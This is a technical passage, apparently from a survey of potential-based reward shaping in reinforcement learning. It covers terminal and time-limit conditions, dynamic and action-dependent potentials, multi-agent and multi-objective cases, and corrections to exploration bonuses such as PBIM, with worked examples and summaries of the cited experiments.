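If the task continues after the cut-off, A is worth 0.9, and only bootstrapping with the potential left in place gives this value. If the task ends there, A is worth 0, and the correct method is to set the potential to 0 and not bootstrap. A designer who follows both pieces of advice, bootstrapping and setting the potential to 0, gets −0.9, which is wrong in both cases. The error may stay hidden for a long time, because a learner that doesn't observe the time mixes these values with correct ones from visits that no cut-off interrupted.

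### Keeping the leftover term on purpose

Setting the final potential to 0 has a drawback in tasks where only reaching a goal earns a reward (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*). Every run from a given start that misses the goal then has the same return, whether it came close to the goal or moved away from it. The shaping rewards may still help early on, but they give no lasting reason to explore near the goal. Cipollone and colleagues therefore don't set the final potential to 0. They accept the resulting bias and train a second agent on the same experience to recover the task's own optimum, which doubles the computation.

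Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, ask when a single agent can tolerate the bias. The leftover term shrinks with γᵀ, so a long enough run makes it too small to matter. Let the potential lie between 0 and Φmax and the task reward between 0 and Rmax. They prove that the optimal policy of the unlimited task stays optimal if the number of steps exceeds

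log_γ [ (V\* − V\*\*) / (Φmax + Rmax/(1 − γ)) ],

where V\* and V\*\* are the expected returns of the best and second-best policies. In the A–B environment with Φ(B) = 2, this is log₀.₉(0.9/12) ≈ 24.6, so 25 steps are enough. Working out the returns directly shows that 8 are enough, so the bound is cautious. It also applies only if one compares deterministic policies. A policy that picks its actions at random can come as close to the best one as we like, which makes the gap V\* − V\*\* zero and the required horizon infinite.

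For tasks with a reward only at the goal, Canonaco and colleagues prove that shaping preserves the ordering of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit, even with a non-zero potential there. The leftover potential then adds to the reward for reaching the goal, and shrinks with each step of delay just as the task reward does. They state the theorem for any bounded potential, but the proof assumes that the potential is highest at the goal and also needs it not to be negative there. The terminal potential of −2 in the A–B environment violates the second condition. Adding 0.9 × (−2) to the reward of 1 gives −0.8, so the agent puts off finishing. In a grid of eight connected rooms, a single Q-learning agent with this kind of shaping learned faster than the two-agent scheme.

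Some planning algorithms need a non-zero potential where planning stops. R-max learns a model of the environment and assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible return. This makes the agent seek out unfamiliar states, which act as terminal states in its plans. Grześ shows that shaping has no effect on where R-max explores if these states have a potential of 0. If the potential is never negative in unfamiliar states and is 0 at known ends of the task, R-max keeps the optimism that its learning guarantee requires, and the potentials can direct it to the more promising unfamiliar states. Earlier work required the potential to be at least as high as the optimal value in every state. Grześ traces that stricter condition to an extra term mistakenly included in the derivation.

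### Tasks without a discount

With γ = 1, the shaping rewards sum to Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) after N steps, and this sum does not shrink as N grows. For tasks in which every policy eventually reaches a terminal state, Grześ calculates the effect by counting visits to each state. The agent enters each intermediate state as often as it leaves it, so the potentials of those states cancel. This leaves the average potential of the terminal states, weighted by the probability of ending in each. Shaping therefore favours policies that are more likely to end in high-potential states. If all terminal states have the same potential C, every policy gains C and the ordering of policies is unchanged.

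A shared terminal value C other than 0 works only without discounting. With γ = 0.9 and C = 10, the agent gains 9 if the episode ends after one step but only 5.9 if it ends after five. In a task that rewards the agent for staying alive, the optimal policy could then be to die immediately.

Some tasks have neither an end nor a discount, such as controlling traffic lights around the clock. Designers then often judge a policy by its average reward per step over the long run. The matching shaping reward is F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over T steps it adds

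[Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)] / T

to the average, which tends to 0 if the potential is bounded. The average reward of every policy is therefore the same with and without shaping. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) proves a version for potentials that also depend on the action, provided that the agent corrects for the potential when it picks its actions.

When the objective is average reward, it is easy to overlook whether the potential is bounded. If a robot moves along an endless track and its potential is the distance covered, Φ(s_T)/T tends to its average speed, so shaping rewards it for going fast. A discount factor copied from other code can also change which behavior is best. With F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the average reward falls by (1 − γ) times the average potential of the states the agent visits. Suppose an agent can settle in a state with a reward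 of 1 per step and a potential of 0, or in one with a reward of 2 and a potential of 20. At γ = 0.9, shaping subtracts 2 per step in the second state and nothing in the first, so the agent prefers the first state even though its original reward is lower.

### Agents that do not see the whole state

The agent often receives only partial information about the state, such as a camera image that does not show what is behind a door. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An agent in a POMDP can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update it after every observation.

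The cancellation works for any sequence of numbers, so a designer can base Φ on the latest observation, the belief or the whole history of the run instead of the state. The shaping rewards still leave only the first and last potentials. This holds even if the agent computes its beliefs from a wrong model of the environment, because the potential of each belief in between is still added once and subtracted once.

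In 2013, Eck, Soh and colleagues introduced potentials over beliefs for agents that plan as they act, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*. Such a potential can be the average of ordinary state potentials under the belief, a measure of how certain the agent is, or a ranking of beliefs that the agent should reach before others. They tested these potentials on RockSample, where a robot earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the grid. A planner that looks only a step or two ahead tends to take the certain reward for leaving. A potential that favoured resolving uncertainty about the rocks before leaving gave much higher task returns at short horizons. All three potentials did better than planning without shaping at the shortest horizons, and none did significantly worse at longer ones.

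This benefit comes from the leftover term. A planner that looks n steps ahead ranks its plans by their rewards plus γⁿ times the potential of the final belief, so the potential acts as an estimate of the value beyond the horizon. If the planner set that potential to 0, it would choose the same plans as without shaping. Keeping the term loses exact invariance. Grześ reports that a later theorem by Eck and colleagues recovers it only as the planning horizon tends to infinity.

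Potentials over histories are useful for subgoals. If a designer gives a high potential to a doorway on the way to the goal, the agent earns a reward on entering the doorway and loses it on the next step. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the potential grow with the number of subgoals reached so far, so it stays high after the agent moves on. They prove that the Q-values shift by the potential of the history, which is the same for every action.

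The learner's state needs to include everything the potential depends on. In the A–B environment, let the potential be 0.5 once the agent has visited B, and 0 before that or at the end of the episode. The first move from A to B earns a shaping reward of 0.45. If the agent goes back to A, its second move to B earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05. A learner with a single table entry for this move gets conflicting rewards, although the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding the number of subgoals reached to the state gives the two moves separate entries. Bahrpeyma likewise concludes that an invariance claim holds over a state description that includes everything the potential uses.

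Okudo and Yamada's proof sums over an infinite run, but their tasks are episodic. Their pseudocode computes the last shaping reward by the same formula as the others, without setting the final potential to 0, so each subgoal reached adds a bonus to the return. Suppose reaching the goal pays 1, each subgoal adds 1 to the potential, and γ = 0.99. A direct route of 20 steps with no subgoals returns 0.83. A 30-step detour through one subgoal returns 0.75 from the task plus a bonus of 0.74, for a total of 1.49, so shaping makes the slower route score higher. Setting the final potential to 0 removes the bonus and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

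### Several agents

With several agents, shaping should preserve the set of Nash equilibria, and the single-agent theorem is enough to prove that it does. If the policies of all agents but one are fixed, those agents become part of the remaining agent's environment. They only affect the transition probabilities, and the theorem holds whatever these are. Shaping therefore doesn't change the remaining agent's best responses. The same argument applies to every agent, so the set of equilibria doesn't change either.

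Grześ credits Devlin and Kudenko (2011) with the proof that potential-based shaping preserves a game's equilibria when the agents share one potential. In the same year, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi proved this for agents with separate potentials, and also proved that no other form of shaping reward preserves the equilibria in every game.

The terminal condition applies here too, as Grześ shows with a two-agent game. One agent first chooses between a safe branch, which ends with a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents pick one of two actions at the same time. The reward is 10 if their actions match and −10 otherwise. A mismatch is never an equilibrium, because the first agent could have taken the safe branch. But if the end state after a mismatch has a potential of 30 and there is no discounting, a mismatch is worth −10 + 30 = 20, more than any other outcome, so it becomes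 an equilibrium.

With correct terminal potentials, the game keeps its equilibria at 10 and 9, but shaping can influence which one the agents reach. If both agents choose at random at first, the risky branch gives an average reward of 0, so the first agent may settle on the safe branch and its reward of 9 before they have learned to match. A high potential at the start of the risky branch acts like a high initial value estimate and may keep the first agent there long enough for both to learn to match. A high potential on the safe branch has the opposite effect. The theorem allows both potentials, so a designer who cares about the difference between 10 and 9 has to measure what the trained agents do.

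### Several objectives

Some tasks have separate rewards, such as for a vehicle's speed and its fuel use, that the designer does not want to combine in advance. Each policy then has a list of returns, one per objective. The policies worth considering form the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another. Mannion and colleagues (2017) extended the invariance result to this setting by proving that potential-based shaping does not alter the Pareto front.

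If each objective has its own potential, shaping lowers every policy's return on that objective by the same amount, the potential of the starting state. A policy that beats another on every objective therefore still does. Choosing between policies by a fixed weighted sum, such as twice the speed score plus the fuel score, also gives the same result as before.

Shaping can change the result of other ways of choosing from the front. Suppose the designer wants the policy whose worst objective is as good as possible, and the candidates return (4, 4) and (10, 1). The first is better, with a worst score of 4 against 1. If the starting state's potentials are 5 for the first objective and 0 for the second, the shaped returns are (−1, 4) and (5, 1), and the second policy looks better, with a worst score of 1 against −1. The designer can avoid this by adding the starting potentials back before comparing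 policies.

### Checklist

All rows assume potentials that stay fixed during training. In every row except the average-reward one, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the task's discount factor.

| Setting | Condition to check | What shaping then preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted task that never ends | The potential is bounded | The ordering of all policies |
| Episodes with terminal states | The potential is 0 in every terminal state | The ordering of all policies |
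| Time limit that belongs to the task | The agent observes the time remaining, and the potential is 0 when time runs out | The ordering of policies over the limited period |
| Time limit used only in training | The learner bootstraps at the cut-off, and the potential keeps its usual value there | The ordering of policies in the unlimited task |
| No discount, and every policy reaches an end | All terminal states have the same potential | The ordering of all policies |
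| Average reward per step | F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the potential is bounded | The average reward of every policy |
| Partial observation | The learner's input includes the belief or history that the potential uses, and the episode-end conditions hold | The ordering of policies that act on that input |
| Several agents | Each agent's shaping reward comes from a potential that meets the conditions above | The set of Nash equilibria, but not which one the agents reach |
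| Several objectives | Each objective has a potential that meets the conditions above | The Pareto front, and the best policy for any fixed weights |

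## When the potential changes during training or depends on actions

Designers often have no good potential when training starts, so they let it improve as the agent learns. They may also know which actions to encourage but not which states are valuable, so they make the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The telescoping sum still works in both cases, but only under conditions that a fixed function of the state meets automatically.

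### Matching the potential on entry and exit

Let Φₖ be the version of the potential in force at step k, when the agent arrives in state sₖ. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential may change at every step if the shaping reward is

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) − Φₖ(sₖ).

The agent reads each state's potential once, on arrival. It gains that number, discounted, for entering the state and loses the same number for leaving, even if the potential has changed in the meantime. Over three steps, the shaping rewards contribute

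[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + γ[γΦ₂(s₂) − Φ₁(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ₃(s₃) − Φ₂(s₂)] = γ³Φ₃(s₃) − Φ₀(s₀).

The terms cancel as they do for a fixed potential. If one bound covers all the versions, and every version is 0 in terminal states, only −Φ₀(s₀) remains. Starting the sum at step k instead gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₖ(s),

which is again the same shift for every action. The proof makes no assumption about where the versions come from, so they can be random and need never settle.

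A programmer who calls the current potential function twice, once for each state, breaks the pairing. The shaping reward is then γΦₖ(sₖ₊₁) − Φₖ(sₖ), and after n steps the total is

γⁿΦₙ(sₙ) − Φ₀(s₀) − Σ γᵏ[Φₖ(sₖ) − Φₖ₋₁(sₖ)],

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n. For every state it enters, the agent loses the amount by which that state's potential rose during the move, or gains the amount by which it fell. This sum depends on the route, so it can change which policy is best.

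In the A–B environment, let Φ(A) = 0 and let Φ(B) start at 3 and fall by 0.3 per step until it reaches 0. Entering B on the first step gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. One step later Φ(B) is 2.7, so leaving gives −2.7, or −2.43 after discounting, and the visit adds 0.27 to the return. While the potential is falling, this gain is larger than the loss from finishing two steps later, so the agent maximizes its return by going back to A four times and finishing on its fifth visit to B.

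| Policy, starting from A | Task reward only | Same version in both terms | Paired versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish on the first visit to B | 0.90 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| Finish on the fifth visit to B | 0.39 | 1.31 | 0.39 |

Using the newer version in both terms gives the same totals here.

Slow changes do less damage. If no state's potential changes by more than 0.01 per step, the leftover sum at γ = 0.9 is at most 0.09 in either direction. It can therefore change the difference between two plans' returns by at most 0.18, which is less than the action gap of 0.19 in B, so finishing stays optimal. A designer can also avoid the mismatch by updating the potential only between episodes.

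### Which decision problem the result covers

Devlin and Kudenko's potential depends on the state and the time. If time is counted from the start of each episode, each pair of state and time is a single state in a larger decision problem, so the theorem for fixed potentials applies. The original task does not depend on time, so its optimal policies remain optimal in the larger problem. A learner that does not observe the time will still receive different rewards for the same move at different times.

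A potential over beliefs, like those of Eck and colleagues, is usually a fixed function whose input changes. The relevant decision problem is then the one whose states are the agent's beliefs. Pairing becomes an issue only if the designer also changes the function.

When the potential comes from the learner's own estimates, the state of the larger problem must include the learner's entire memory. The telescoping sum still holds for each run, but the learner passes through this larger problem only once and does not represent most of its state. It stores one estimate for each environment state and action, and those estimates may have been learned under different versions of the potential.

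Suppose the learner last tried finishing from B when Φ(B) was 3, and accurately estimated the action's value under that potential as 1 − 3 = −2. It last tried going back when Φ(B) was 0.5, and estimated that value as 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. A greedy learner will now wrongly go back, even though every shaping reward was correctly paired. If the potential settles and the learner keeps trying both actions, the two estimates will eventually be offset by the same amount and the learner will rank the actions correctly. The telescoping sum does not guarantee this if the potential keeps drifting.

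A tabular learner can remove this problem by lowering every estimate in a state by Φₖ₊₁(s) − Φₖ(s) whenever the potential changes. Each update to the table then matches the one an unshaped learner would make, so the agent behaves as if its estimates had started at Φ₀ and the potential had never changed. Without this adjustment, a changing potential affects a tabular learner differently from a good initial guess, but only because of the outdated estimates. Devlin and Kudenko prove that no choice of initial estimates can reproduce the effect in general, and they recommend dynamic potentials to designers who want to keep influencing exploration during training.

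An experiment tested the result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gave 100. Every time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new potential at random, either between 0 and 50 or between 0 and the distance to the goal. The second kind encourages the agent to move away from the goal. In 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the Q-learning agents learned the 41-step route with both kinds of potential, though more slowly than without shaping.

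The random draws in this test follow the same distribution throughout training, so the average shaping rewards are those of a fixed potential, which is 25 everywhere in the first case and about half the distance to the goal in the second. The learner only has to average out the noise. A potential that drifts in one direction for a long time, as a learned value estimate may, is a harder test.

Their second experiment used a two-agent game like the one Grześ analysed, but with a safe branch that gives a reward of only 5, compared with 10 for matching actions on the risky branch. Unshaped agents learned the policy that earns the reward of 10 in fewer than a tenth of the runs. Agents with random potentials learned it more often, even when the state after a mismatch always had the highest potential. No group settled on mismatching, so the potentials changed only which equilibrium the agents reached.

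### Using the learner's value estimates as the potential

The task's optimal value function would be an ideal potential, and a learner that estimates Q-values already has an approximation to it: V(s), the highest current estimate in state s. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use Φ(s) = ηV(s), where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The potential changes with every training step, and both terms of the shaping reward use the same version. The learner therefore moves its estimate for an action towards

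r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)V(s′).

Since the versions are not paired, the method needs its own proof. Adamczyk and colleagues treat the potential as part of the update. Take two tables of estimates that differ by at most D in any entry, and update every entry in both. The term −ηV(s) can make the new tables differ by at most |η|D, and the last term by at most γ|1 + η|D. If

|η| + γ|1 + η| < 1,

every round brings the tables closer by at least a fixed factor, so all starting estimates lead to the same final table. The condition holds for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The final Q-values are

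Q(s, a) − [η/(1 + η)]V\*(s),

where Q and V\* are the optimal values for the task reward alone. The shift is the same for every action in a state, so the greedy policy is optimal for the task. (The theorem as printed gives the final potential as V\*/(1 + η), but the proof gives ηV\*/(1 + η).) As the estimates settle, the potential stops changing and the leftover sum vanishes. This is recovery in the limit, not exact invariance.

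The proven range allows very little positive shaping. At γ = 0.9, η must be below about 0.053, and at γ = 0.99 it must be below about 0.005. With η = 0.05 in the A–B environment, the potential of B settles at about 0.048, compared with an optimal value of 1.

Adamczyk and colleagues explain the effect of larger values of η using TD(0), a temporal-difference method that learns only the values of states. They show that their shaping has the same effect in TD(0) as dividing all rewards by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η. Dividing the rewards by a positive constant does not change the optimal policies, so the higher learning rate accounts for both the faster learning and the risk of instability.

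The instability appears in the A–B environment when all estimates start at zero, η = 2, and every estimate moves all the way to its target in each round. The value estimate for B then goes to 1, −1, 9.29 and about −17.6, and the swings keep growing. Smaller steps would help, because a TD(0) learner that moves a tenth of the way at η = 2 behaves like an unshaped learner that moves three tenths of the way.

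In a 7 × 7 grid with γ = 0.8, convergence kept getting faster as η rose to roughly three times the proven limit of about 0.11. The best setting needed about 20 per cent fewer rounds than no shaping. Adamczyk and colleagues then added the method to DQN, a version of Q-learning that estimates Q-values with a neural network, and trained it on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each. They tried six positive values of η from 0.5 to 10, with five runs per setting, and for each game compared the best value with no shaping. Scores improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and by more than 100 per cent in five, and fell in six. The median score across games, on a scale where human performance is 100 per cent, rose from 45 to 60 per cent.

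The counts of improved games are probably too high, because with only five runs per setting, the best of six values will sometimes beat a single baseline by luck. The curves for fixed values of η are better evidence, and they also show a benefit, with the best overall results at η ≈ 2. At γ = 0.99, a usual discount for Atari, that is about 400 times the proven limit, so the theorem does not cover the settings that worked best. Negative values did worse than even η = 10, although the theorem allows them down to −1.

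The method worked much better with potentials from the network that changed at every step than with those from the slowly updated copy that DQN keeps to make its targets more stable. This is surprising because the copy would seem to be the safer source of V.

### Potentials that depend on the action

An instructor is often better at naming good actions than at scoring states. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action, with two kinds of shaping reward. Look-ahead advice uses the action a′ that the agent takes next:

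F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

Look-back advice uses the previous state and action, written here as s⁻ and a⁻:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s⁻, a⁻)/γ.

With look-ahead advice, the telescoping sum leaves −Φ(s, a), so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

The shift now differs between actions, and it lowers the value of the actions the instructor marked as good. The agent must therefore add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before comparing actions.

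Suppose an instructor wants the agent to finish in the A–B environment and sets Φ(B, finish) = 0.5, with all other potentials at 0. If the agent finishes whenever it is in B, finishing has a shaped value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Going back once and finishing on the next visit still has a value of 0.81, so an agent that takes the action with the higher shaped value goes back. But if it always goes back, going back is worth 0 and finishing again has the higher value, 0.5. A learner that does not add the potential back therefore has no policy to settle on. With the potential added back, finishing is worth 1 and going back at most 0.81, as in the original task.

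Potentials that depend only on the state never need this step, so code written for them will run without errors on action-dependent potentials but can give the wrong policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise makes policy invariance conditional on removing action-dependent potentials from the final Q-values.

Look-back advice doesn't require adding anything back, because its sum leaves −Φ(s⁻, a⁻)/γ, which the agent can no longer influence when it chooses its next action. However, the reward for an action in a given state now depends on how the agent got there, so the estimates average over different arrivals. In an episodic task, the last action's potential must also count as 0, because no later step cancels it. Wiewiora and colleagues worked out the theory only for look-ahead advice.

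### The claim that any reward can become safe advice

Even with action potentials, an instructor cannot directly specify a reward for good behaviour. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) point out that if Φ(s, a) is 1 for a recommended action and 0 for everything else, an undiscounted agent receives a shaping reward of −1 for taking that action. To make the reward positive, the instructor would also have to assign potentials to the states and actions that follow, which requires knowing how the environment works. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning suitable potentials automatically from any reward R† the instructor provides.

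Their agent learns a second table of values, Φ(s, a), alongside its Q-values. This table estimates the return from −R†, the instructor's reward with its sign reversed. Once it has converged for a given policy, it satisfies the Bellman equation for that policy,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)].

Rearranging gives

γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a),

so the look-ahead shaping reward equals the instructor's reward on average. While the table is still changing, the method pairs the versions correctly, with Φₜ for the pair the agent leaves and Φₜ₊₁ for the pair it reaches. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that one could start the table at zero, act greedily on the shaped Q-values and still obtain the task's optimal policy.

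Harutyunyan and colleagues correctly show that the shaping rewards summed from time 0 telescope to −Φ₀(s, a), but they then wrongly apply this shift to every state and action at every later time. A return that starts at time t is shifted by −Φₜ(s, a), so the shift −Φ₀(s, a) applies only to the first state and action of training. By the time the agent has learned anything from the advice, Φₜ is no longer zero, and it differs between actions. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, identified the error and derived the correct rule: choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a).

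The necessity half of the 1999 theorem gives another reason to doubt the claim. If the shaping reward equals R† on average for every state and action, the agent has the same Q-values as one that receives R† as a plain bonus. Some bonuses change the optimal policy, so the method cannot both reproduce every R† and preserve the optimal policy when the agent chooses actions greedily.

Suppose the bonus is again 0.5 for moving from A to B, and the agent currently finishes whenever it reaches B. The second table converges to −0.5 for the move from A, 0 for finishing and 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 for going back. The shaped Q-values in B are then 1 − 0 = 1 for finishing and 0.81 + 0.45 = 1.26 for going back, so a greedy agent starts to go back. Once it always does so, the value of going back rises to about 2.37, the same as with the plain bonus, and the agent keeps looping. With the correct rule, the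 agent adds the table's current value of −2.37 to the Q-value for going back, which lowers the total to 0 and makes finishing the better choice.

The 2015 experiments did not reveal the error. In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, the advice rewarded moves right and down. An agent that received this advice as a plain bonus did worse and worse as it learned to collect the bonus forever, while the agent with learned potentials reached the goal sooner than one without advice. In a second task, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 10,000 steps. With each method using its own best discount, the agent with learned potentials (discount 0.4) averaged 9,982 steps in the last tenth of training, against 5,115 for the agent without advice (discount 0.8). With a discount of 0.8, the agent with learned potentials averaged 8,662.

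The advice was good in both tasks, so an agent that followed it too closely could still score well. The runs also lasted only 100 episodes, and the shaping reward matches the advice only once the second table has converged. Faster learning under these conditions is weak evidence about which policy is optimal in the end.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore tested bad advice in a 2 × 2 grid, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and the instructor adds 1 for each move away from it. The learner used Sarsa with a discount of 0.3, and its rate of random actions fell from 0.1 to 0. Averaged over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not converge to the shortest route. Raising the initial rate of random actions to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help. The version with the corrected rule found the shortest route.

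Behboudian and colleagues found that when they gave the corrected agent good advice in the same grid, it learned more slowly than an agent without advice. They attribute this to a difference in timing. Positive advice makes Φ more and more negative, and the agent adds the latest value of Φ when it chooses an action, but its Q-values come from shaping rewards that used earlier, less negative values. The correction therefore subtracts more than the shaping has added so far.

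This happens the first time the agent finishes the task in the A–B environment. Suppose the advice gives a reward of 1 for finishing, both tables start at zero, and each update removes half of the error. On the first finish, the shaping reward is 0 because Φ is still 0. The shaped Q-value rises to 0.5 and Φ falls to −0.5, so their sum is 0, and the agent still values finishing and going back equally even though it finished as advised. After the second finish, the sum is 0.25. Without advice, the learner's estimate would be 0.5 after the first finish and 0.75 after the second.

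Later work has accepted the correction. Forbes and colleagues report that the 2015 conversion can change the optimal policy, and Bahrpeyma moves the scheme from G1 to G5. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021), a journal article on the same problem, leaves the task reward unchanged and lets the advice influence the choice of actions with a weight that falls to zero.

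## Correcting exploration bonuses so that they keep the optimum

An exploration bonus needs no instructor. It pays the agent for reaching states that are new to it or that it predicts badly, so a designer can use the same bonus in many tasks. A simple version counts visits:

F = α/n(s),

where n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s and α sets the size of the bonus. In large environments the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so designers often use prediction errors instead. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains a neural network to predict the next state and pays the agent in proportion to the error. Random Network Distillation (RND) trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network on the current state. The error is usually large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent returns to them.

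These bonuses cause a problem because they are all positive and no later penalty cancels them, so a detour through unfamiliar states collects more than the direct route. No fixed function of the state can serve as their potential, because the same move earns α the first time, α/2 the second time and α/3 the third, whereas a fixed potential would give the same amount each time. That alone would do no harm, since a potential may depend on the history of the run.

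### Noise that never becomes familiar

Suppose the agent in the A–B environment sees a picture whenever it enters B, and earns a bonus equal to its error in predicting the picture. The error starts at 0.5. If the picture is always the same and the error halves with each visit, the bonus soon falls below the threshold of 0.211, and finishing becomes optimal again. If B shows a new random picture each time, the error stays at 0.5 and looping remains optimal however long the agent trains.

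Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues demonstrated it in 2018 by putting a screen of random images into a simulated maze. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes this experiment and an unplanned case in which the flickering bushes of a Pokémon game distracted an agent in the same way.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) reproduces the failure in an environment with eight states, S0 to S7. The agent starts in S0, and only S7 gives a task reward. In S1 and S2 the agent can also "watch TV", which moves it to one of these two states at random. A simple model predicts the next state from past counts. It predicts every other transition correctly after seeing it once, but it can predict the result of watching TV correctly at most half the time. The bonus is η/2 times the distance between the predicted and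 actual state, so watching TV gives an average bonus of about η/4 per step forever. When η was 4 or more, a Q-learning agent reliably settled on watching TV and received almost no task reward.

RND avoids this trap because it predicts features of the current picture rather than which picture comes next. If the screen has only a few pictures, they all become familiar, but an endless supply of new pictures would still hold the agent's attention. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents with RND also tend to seek out danger, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls".

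A designer can reduce α until the bad behaviour disappears, or let the bonus fade during training. Reducing α also weakens exploration and gives no general guarantee about the optimal policies. The four corrections below keep a bonus but are meant to remove its effect on the optimum.

### Repaying the bonus when the episode ends

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when it repays all of them. If the episode has N steps and Fₜ is the bonus at step t, the auxiliary reward at step N is

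−[F_{N−1}/γ + F_{N−2}/γ² + … + F₁/γᴺ⁻¹].

The divisions by γ compensate for the delay. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 at step 3 offsets a bonus of 0.81 at step 1, because the agent discounts the penalty by 0.9² = 0.81.

The easiest way to see why this works is to treat the bonuses as a loan. Let Φₜ be what the agent owes at the start of step t:

Φₜ = F_{t−1}/γ + F_{t−2}/γ² + … + F₁/γᵗ⁻¹.

Then γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ = Fₜ. Every bonus therefore already has the potential-based form if the potential may depend on the history. What it lacks is the terminal condition, since the agent still owes Φ when the episode ends. Setting the final potential to 0, as Grześ does for ordinary shaping, produces exactly the charge above. (Forbes and colleagues derive the same charge from a potential that uses future bonuses.)

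From step t onwards, the remaining auxiliary rewards add −Φₜ to the return. This amount is fixed before step t, so the agent's next action cannot change it, and the ranking of actions stays the same. The proof requires that the bonus at each step not depend on the agent's later actions. ICM and RND meet this condition, but most bonuses for "empowerment", which measure how much influence the agent will have over future states, do not.

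The episode must also end, because the correction subtracts the accumulated bonuses on the last step. In the A–B environment with a bonus of 0.5 for entering B, an agent that finishes immediately receives 1 − 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.44 on the last step, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.9, as in the original task. An agent that loops forever never reaches the subtraction and keeps its bonus return of 2.63. A time limit of 100 steps would force the subtraction, but the amount subtracted would by then be about 89,000.

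With any potential over histories, the learner's input must also include what the potential depends on, which here is the debt. Suppose a new route and a familiar route both lead to the same state X, from which the agent finishes. The agent earns a bonus of 0.9 on the new route, so it owes 1 on the last step. On the familiar route it earns and owes nothing. A Q-learning agent that stores one value for X averages the two charges and applies the result to both routes. The new route therefore always looks better by 0.9, even though the true totals are equal.

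### Experiments with repayment at the end

When bonuses are always positive, the correction at the end of every episode is a large penalty, even if the agent has just reached its goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the running average bonus from each bonus before applying the final correction. The auxiliary rewards then average about zero, both during the episode and at its end.

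They tested both versions in DoorKey, a grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The only task reward is 1 at the goal, and the bonus was α/n(s), with visits counted separately in each episode. The learner was PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps, with a recurrent network that gave it some memory of the episode. The table shows the training steps until convergence, in millions, and the average episode length afterwards.

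| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95; 35.9 steps | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Uncorrected | 1.46; 37.3 steps | 2.88; 60.5 steps | 6.07; 62.0 steps |
| PBIM | 2.29; 37.1 steps | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Normalised PBIM | 1.67; 36.4 steps | 1.67; 51.8 steps | 1.26; 51.2 steps |

In the right-hand column, where the uncorrected bonus changes the optimal policy most often, normalised PBIM needed about a fifth of the training time. Plain PBIM failed in two of the three settings, although the theorem also covers it. The reported spread is across 16 parallel processes rather than independent training runs, so it gives little idea of how much the results would vary between runs.

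A second experiment used RND with a tabular Q-learning agent on a grid with a cliff between the start and the goal. Over ten runs, agents with uncorrected RND or plain PBIM did not learn to reach the goal, while agents with normalised PBIM did as well as agents without a bonus. Forbes and colleagues attribute plain PBIM's failure to the large penalty at the end, but the problem with shared states may also have contributed, because the Q-learning agent had no memory of its debt.

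On a longer grid of 4 × 50 squares, agents trained with normalised PBIM earned significantly higher returns than agents trained with no bonus, while agents trained with uncorrected RND did not. None of the agents learned a stable route, and their average returns were so low that they must still have been falling off the cliff.

### Repaying in instalments

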